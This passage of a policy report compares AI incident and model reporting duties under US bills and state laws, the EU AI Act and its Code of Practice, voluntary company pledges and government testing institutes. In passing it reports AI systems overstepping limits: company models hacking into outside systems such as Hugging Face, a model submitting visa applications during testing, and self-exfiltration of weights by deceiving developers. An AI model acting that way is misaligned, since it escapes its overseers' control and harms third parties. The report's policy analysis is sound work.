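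If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. An initial order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Federal officials could not restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way. An administration that wanted to use export controls, as Commerce did against Anthropic in June, would need another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

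In exchange, states could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new" and so are not barred. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue over violations.

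The bill's ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for reporting incidents, and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. California could stop receiving reports months before federal reporting began. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

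Another weakness is that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may one day need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the law. Even so, the federal definition of an incident is so much better than the states' that trading the states' rules for the federal ones would probably give officials more information, provided Congress closed the gap at the start.

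### Reporting how AI helps to build AI

None of these laws requires a company to report how much of its research its own models do. A developer could hand most of its research to AI within a year and still comply with SB 53, as long as it summarised whatever risk assessments it made. The FRONTIER Act has the same limitation. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

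The case for such a duty is that officials would otherwise have little warning if progress suddenly sped up. *Trust but Verify* also identifies AI that fully automates AI research as a challenge California will have to address. Companies might measure AI's contribution in incompatible ways, so a rule would need to define what to count, such as the share of experiments that ran without human direction. New York may not need a new statute to try this, because its office can require additional reports that promote safety and transparency. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

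## European Union reporting duties and the negotiated code

California, New York and Illinois wrote the details of their reporting duties into statute. The European Union's AI Act imposes the duty in a few lines, and a chapter of about 40 pages in a separate code of practice describes how a developer can meet it. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with AI companies and many others. Developers may decline to sign the code, but the duty still applies to them.

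### The duty in the Act

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Act has no revenue test. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so EU officials can learn about a large model while the company is still training it.

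Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and protect the models from cyberattack. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The Act does not set a reporting deadline in days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists a fixed period among the four things a reporting duty needs to be enforceable in practice, and so counts this duty as incomplete. That is a little harsh, since the Commission could still punish a company that waited six months, though it would struggle to prove that a two-week delay was "undue".

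### What signatories send before and at release

The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer that signs to first write a safety framework. For each main risk, the framework must define measurable tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. A developer might estimate a 60% chance that within a year one of its models will be able to attack a well-defended network without help. None of the American state laws requires such a forecast.

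The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so officials may get as little as a week to read it before release.

The second document is the model report, which is due by the time of release. Among other things, it must contain:

- an account of how the company has used the model, including to develop other models
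- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from the outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

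The code's rule on evaluation results makes it harder for a company to show officials only its most reassuring tests. A signatory must hand over every relevant result. It must also provide random samples, so it cannot pick flattering ones. The AI Office may ask for more samples, but it still depends on the company to disclose that a test took place.

EU officials receive the model report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. California officials read the same redacted version as the public. The national security exception could matter for American developers, since some of what they learn about their models comes from tests with US intelligence agencies.

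A signatory must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if something materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. These updates suit AI better than the one-off notices that the EPA received about new chemicals.

The timing of the first report is a weakness. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly supplies an interim version with its argument about risk. Officials might not see the test results until three weeks after customers get the model. The code also sets no deadline for a report before a company starts using a model internally. During internal use like that before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI Office would have to rely on forecasts in earlier documents.

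### Incident reports

A signatory's deadline for a first incident report depends on what its model was involved in:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

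The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to start it. The ten-day deadline for reporting a death is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

The EU reports must contain much more, however. The first must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The American state laws do not require companies to explain the cause.

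Companies investigate themselves, though, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation. Signatories do not have to report each near miss separately, but they must consider near misses when they reassess a model, and they include patterns of near misses in a report if these seem connected to a serious incident. Officials might learn of a series of near misses that leads to nothing worse only through an updated model report, if at all.

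### Signing and declining

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

The code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 allows companies to rely on a code to "demonstrate compliance" only until a European harmonised standard, which is a separate set of technical rules, is published. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the code's signatories as benefiting from a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 grants that presumption to companies that follow the harmonised standards.

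The Commission's undated list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act. It later signed the White House's voluntary accord.

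A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, for instance by submitting its own framework and explaining how each part satisfies Article 55. This gives it more freedom, but it must justify its whole approach without knowing in advance whether officials will accept it. The code's 2-, 5-, 10- and 15-day deadlines do not apply to it. If one of its models contributed to a death, it could argue that reporting after three weeks was not an undue delay, although officials would probably compare that with the ten days its competitors had accepted.

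### How the code changed during drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took about nine months, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped found the British government's AI testing institute. The drafting involved nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission also held separate workshops for model providers.

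The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for the most capable models. The final chapter has ten, partly because the drafters merged several commitments rather than dropping them. The duties to notify the AI Office, for example, moved into the commitments on frameworks and model reports.

Some duties became weaker. The third draft dropped the key performance indicators, which would have helped officials judge whether a company was keeping each commitment. That draft still had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who gave officials information about risks. The final version lists not retaliating as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", so workers must rely mostly on existing EU whistleblowing law for protection.

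The chairs wrote in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments to replace the indicators. The final code kept a full commitment to report serious incidents.

Participants also disagreed over whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. The compromise requires signatories to consider five broad types of risk, including risks to rights, but names only four specific risks that they must all assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have much more choice about whether to assess discrimination, so their model reports may contain little about it.

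### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from providers. It can also evaluate a model, either itself or through appointed experts, and require the provider to give access. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance, though a compliance evaluation is normally allowed only if the information the Commission has gathered is insufficient.

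If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk. A spokesman said in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation in California. A company can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

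The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. Through this channel, the office can learn about things a company has left out of its reports.

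### Models that never leave the company

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model "on the market" in the EU. It is unclear whether they cover a model that a developer uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments on both sides.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also exempts pre-release testing, along with models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer could argue that a model used only by its researchers fits all of these descriptions.

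The best counter-argument relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under this recital, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. A model that writes code or runs experiments needs tools and access to the company's computers, so the developer builds it into a larger AI system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "market".

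Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law to work out what counts as scientific research. That law distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study deception would be exempt, but using an AI agent to build next year's commercial model would not.

But recital 97 also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, if people's rights are not affected. This would clearly exclude an assistant that books meeting rooms, but probably not an agent that writes much of a developer's next product. The Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, so the Act probably reaches an internal agent that a developer's European staff use to build products. The case is much weaker for a research model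 that only staff in California use. A recital can help interpret the law but cannot override it, so even the stronger case is uncertain.

The question became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and argues that companies cannot assume such models are exempt. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to.

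### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough to meet this definition, which is far below California's threshold for catastrophic harm.

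DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes Article 55. The code does not settle what the terms mean either, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* concludes that companies have some leeway over what to report.

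Cyberattacks are the main difficulty because the code sets a deadline for reporting them, but the Act's list of harms does not mention them. A break-in that exposed personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, while one that exposed only source code might not. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

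### Stolen weights

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that outsiders have copied the weights of a model it sells in both Europe and California. Nobody has been hurt, and the thieves have not yet used the model.

If the developer signed the code, the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches appears to apply. These breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the code's glossary defines to include access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor". The first report would be due on 6 March, an update by 3 April, and the final report 60 days after the company resolved the incident. No company can be certain of retrieving a copied file, but the code requires it to rectify the harm only "if possible", so it could close the incident once it had secured its systems and dealt with the remaining risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*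 also treats theft of weights as a serious incident.

The company's lawyers could object that the deadlines apply only to serious incidents, and that the code gives priority to the Act's definition. Copying a file does not make an AI system malfunction, and none of the four harms has clearly occurred. The AI Office could reply that the weights are valuable property and that the theft seriously damaged their value. But this would be hard to argue, because the company still has its own copy.

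The code makes more sense if the theft of model weights starts a five-day reporting deadline, since the drafters had little reason to mention stolen weights if they thought the theft would rarely be reportable. On a strict reading of the Act, however, the theft doesn't start a deadline. A developer that didn't sign the code would have to comply only with the Act, and could decide that it had nothing to report.

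A signatory whose model weights were stolen would probably have to tell the AI Office eventually in any case. Its model report must explain why the risks are acceptable, and that explanation will normally depend on safeguards that the thieves could remove. The company would therefore have to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" and send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

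In California, discovering the theft on 1 March would not set a reporting deadline, because unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, as METR's summary of SB 53 confirms. If the thieves used the model to injure someone and the developer learned of the injury on 1 September, its report would be due on 16 September, more than six months after it discovered the theft. If the model had instead copied its own weights by deceiving its developer, California could require a report of the deception even if nobody was hurt.

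### Did companies write their own duties?

One argument for a negotiated code is that it can be more detailed than legislation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls the code's incident commitment the EU's "most operationally detailed" instrument on incident reporting. Legislators would have struggled to write rules about random samples of model outputs, and such rules would soon have gone out of date. The code took nine months to draft, while the Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Most leading Western developers accepted the code, so the AI Office can compare their reports in a common format.

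Companies arguably had more influence than the other participants, because only they could refuse to sign, and a code without signatures would have been of little use. The drafts do not show who asked for each change, but dropping the performance indicators made the commitments harder to check. A stricter revision would also need companies' acceptance, so the code may be revised quickly only when the changes suit them.

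The Commission had some leverage in return, because under the Act it could have imposed common rules if the code had been late or inadequate. That is a stronger position than the White House has with its voluntary accord, because a company that rejected the EU code would still have been subject to Article 55.

The criticism that companies wrote their own duties is strongest for safety standards, because each signatory sets its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, though it must justify its choices to the AI Office. The criticism is weaker for reporting. Signatories agreed to submit unredacted reports, meet fixed deadlines and provide an analysis of causes, which together go well beyond what the American states require.

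The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, so a commitment in the code that goes further than the Act works much like a pledge. To fine a signatory that didn't report stolen weights, the Commission would have to show that the theft was a serious incident under the Act, or that failing to report it breached another of the Act's duties. Legislators could settle this by adding serious cybersecurity breaches and the theft of weights to the Act's definition of a serious incident.

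## Pledges negotiated between governments and AI developers

A developer that refuses to sign the EU's code must still obey the AI Act. Most other agreements between governments and AI developers are not backed by law. The three most important of these are the commitments the Biden White House obtained in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the accord that six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all three.

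| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 in July 2023, 8 more that September, Apple in July 2024 | 16 in May 2024, 4 more later | 6 |
| Promised disclosure | Reports on significant new models; sharing of information about risks | A safety framework, with extra detail for trusted recipients | Reports from internal teams and auditors |
| Recipient | The public, other companies and governments | The public and, "as appropriate", home governments | A committee of the company's own board |
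| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at first; the companies agreed dates in December 2026 |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House AI safety accord, according to The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*. Eight more companies joined in September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

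Two of the eight commitments concerned sharing information outside the company. Companies would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests and limitations, and would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The other six included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images and sound.

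Neither disclosure promise had a deadline, so a company could publish its report a year after release without being late, or count joining an industry group as working toward information sharing. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 given as one example of that frontier. They left unclear whether this threshold would rise as models improved.

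The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it might have treated a broken pledge as deception. But it would have struggled to prove that a company had broken a pledge to "work toward" something.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The companies that signed at the Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, came from a wider range of countries. They included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

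Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. This promise went further than anything in the 2023 commitments, though each company set its own thresholds.

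A company could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal especially sensitive commercial information. It was supposed to share these with "trusted actors" such as its home government, but only "as appropriate", and it could decide for itself what was appropriate. Zhipu's home government is China's, so the promise did not entitle British or American officials to the details Zhipu left out.

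### The accord of September 2026

The accord's signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that Trump published the same text as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

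Each company agreed to:

- use internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" (alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) and to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work
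- appoint an "independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from these teams and auditors.

The accord presents these steps as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the companies did not promise to share the auditors' findings outside the company. It therefore commits them to less disclosure than either earlier pledge. It does commit them to hire an outsider to assess their controls as a whole, which neither earlier pledge did.

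Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that it is not legally binding. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that broke its promise would owe no fine, though it might be embarrassed and might anger the president.

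Three months before the signing, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market. A signatory could reasonably fear similar treatment if it angered the president by ignoring the accord, but the text specifies no penalty for a breach, so the company would have to guess at the consequences. A statutory fine is easier to plan for, and a company can challenge it in court.

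The administration soon asked for information that the companies had not promised. In October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four senior officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026).

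No federal statute requires companies to comply with that demand. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, but one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

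### Deadlines and auditors

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it now owns. They agreed on the accord's first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out from a White House statement:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
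| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord |

The commitments vary in strength. The companies "committed" to having the standards by the end of January but "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must hire the auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

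Under these terms, the auditors report to the company's board committee and do not have to tell the government anything. Neither the accord nor the December dates require the committee to pass on the auditors' findings. The roadmap is the only item a company has agreed to announce. Officials could still ask to see an audit, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House might agree.

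European officials may have a right to see the audits, although the White House, which negotiated them, does not. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, so they must send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators. If an audit under the accord counts as such a report, the AI Office would receive it. The companies could argue that it doesn't count because the auditor assessed their controls and not a particular model.

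Illinois, by contrast, will require companies to publish a summary of each audit. But its audits don't start until 2028, so the accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year earlier.

Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of separately. That may work for discussing standards, but it would be a poor way to report incidents, because a company's reports would go through its competitors.

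### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%.

Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study could credit only what companies disclosed, so a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unguarded. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, since those details could help thieves. But without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether these companies kept their commitment.

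The study therefore measures both whether companies acted and whether they told anyone. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. The 2026 accord provides for a verifier but not for disclosure.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

A pledge to publish a framework by a certain date is much easier to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline, all among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The signatories not on METR's list included IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu.

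The pledge can have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit. It probably did prompt several of the nine, because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just in time for the Paris summit. xAI's was only a draft. The company said it would produce a revised version within three months, missed that deadline, and published the final framework in August.

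*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise.

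Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The companies had promised in Seoul to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, but without a clear threshold nobody can tell when that promise applies. Companies can also revise their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

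### Late and missing model reports

The 2023 signatories promised a public report on each significant new model. Most major releases since then have had one, but not always on time:

| Model | Release | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
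| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI explained the missing report by telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The 2023 commitments did not make clear whether the threshold for reporting stayed at its July 2023 level or rose with the industry. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, so it needed a report if the threshold was fixed. If the threshold rose, the model did not need one, because stronger models were already on sale.

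Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model, which it treated as different from a full release, and people used it for three weeks without a safety report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments require "public transparency" but set no deadline, so nobody could settle the dispute, and Google faced no further action.

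xAI never signed the 2023 commitments, and the Seoul ones do not mention a report for each model. Its six-week delay may not have broken any promise. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that repeated these delays could now face a penalty.

### Which promises companies kept

Companies were quickest to take steps that required little effort and were visible to the public. Within a week of the July 2023 pledge, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, through which they could share information. Publishing a framework also takes little effort, especially when the company chooses the contents.

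A year after the first pledge, Heikkilä (2024), in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, found that companies had done more on technical measures, such as watermarks and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), than on transparency and accountability. Cost does not fully explain this difference, because red-teaming takes skilled people and time. A company that sells a chatbot wants to find its flaws before customers do, so it would do much of this work without a pledge.

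The pledges had the least visible effect where keeping them would cost a company money and outsiders could not check whether it had kept them. The clearest example is the protection of model weights. A commitment to stop development is probably another, although no company has publicly reported reaching the point where it would have to stop.

### The case for pledges

Supporters of pledges point out that they can be agreed faster than laws. The Biden White House called in the heads of four AI companies in May 2023 and had signed pledges by July. SB 53, the first of the state laws, did not take effect until January 2026. In the two and a half years between, most of what the American public learned about the safety of new models came from documents that companies published by choice.

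Pledges can also cover developers in countries that have no statute. Naver and G42 published frameworks although neither South Korea nor the United Arab Emirates required one at the time. Coverage was patchy, since Samsung and Zhipu did not publish any, but two frameworks were better than none. In the United States, Trump still opposes new federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive", according to Duball. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the 2026 accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open.

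The best argument for the earlier pledges is that lawmakers later copied them. Safety frameworks and model reports began as voluntary documents, and California's law and the EU's code now require both. Existing frameworks showed legislators that companies could write them, which made it harder to argue that the duty was unworkable. But the states also copied a weakness of the pledges by letting each company decide how strict its framework should be.

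The accord may follow the same path. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already provide for outside audits. A year of audits under the accord could give lawmakers evidence of what auditors can find, if the results are published.

### The case against them

Critics say pledges are too vague to break, and the disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro support this view. In both cases, the company had done nothing wrong under a plausible reading of its promise. The December dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, but mainly about steps such as hiring an auditor. A company can complete those steps without learning whether its controls work.

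The lack of a remedy matters most when a company's interests conflict with its pledges. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By then, OpenAI had signed two pledges on managing such risks. The accord addresses this problem by requiring that the internal team report to independent directors as well as to executives. It is unclear whether the directors would overrule a chief executive during a race with competitors. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks.

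The complaint that pledges collapse when politics change has weaker support. Anthropic removed a page about its Biden-era commitments from its website in early 2025, soon after Trump took office, but said it still stood by them. Several model reports were late that year, perhaps because companies no longer felt watched, but pressure to release quickly explains the delays at least as well. The longest delay, for GPT-4o, came under Biden, whose officials had negotiated the promise.

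Biden's reporting duty did not survive the change of president either, whereas the 2023 signatories had said that their commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues. Pledges and executive orders are both much less durable than statutes.

Nobody can sue a company for breaking a pledge it made only in the accord, but the company can make the pledge enforceable by writing it into its safety framework. If a signatory's framework says that an independent auditor will check its controls every year, California's attorney general can sue under SB 53 when the company skips a year.

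## How testing institutes without legal powers obtain access and information

A company that keeps a pledge usually publishes what it has found about its own models, whereas a testing institute asks for the models themselves. The main institutes in the United States and Britain cannot compel companies to provide models, but companies have given the American institute enough of them for dozens of evaluations. There is much less evidence that either institute learns what only the company knows, such as how its models have recently behaved in internal use.

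Britain and the United States set up their institutes around the time of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Both later dropped "safety" from their institute's name, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the administration renamed the American centre again, as CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

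### An access agreement, step by step

The American centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, describes how the arrangement works in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

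The company gives the centre access to a model before the public can use it, often in a version with weaker safeguards or none. If a model normally refuses to help plan a cyberattack, someone testing the public version would learn mainly how well the refusals hold up. With a version without safeguards, the tester can find out what the model could do for a criminal who got past the refusals or stole the weights.

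The announcement gives no minimum period for testing. As described, the arrangement would let a company deliver a model three days before release, which would leave time for only the quickest tests.

The centre then tests the model for abilities and risks relevant to national security, in classified facilities if necessary. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that the centre convenes. The centre can test the model again after release, which is useful because developers keep changing their products.

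The agreements are also meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". If testers find that a simple trick defeats a safeguard, they can tell the company, which can fix the flaw, delay the release or do neither.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that were still unreleased. The total also includes evaluations done after release, so it is unclear how many came early enough to change a company's plans.

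The announcement does not mention publication. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published joint results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release. The American centre has since stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, ABC News reported.

The announcement also does not set out how either side can leave. The older agreements are memoranda of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions without binding them, and the centre has no power to punish a company that withdraws. The government can also reopen the terms. A spokesperson told Axios in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

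### What a company gains from being tested

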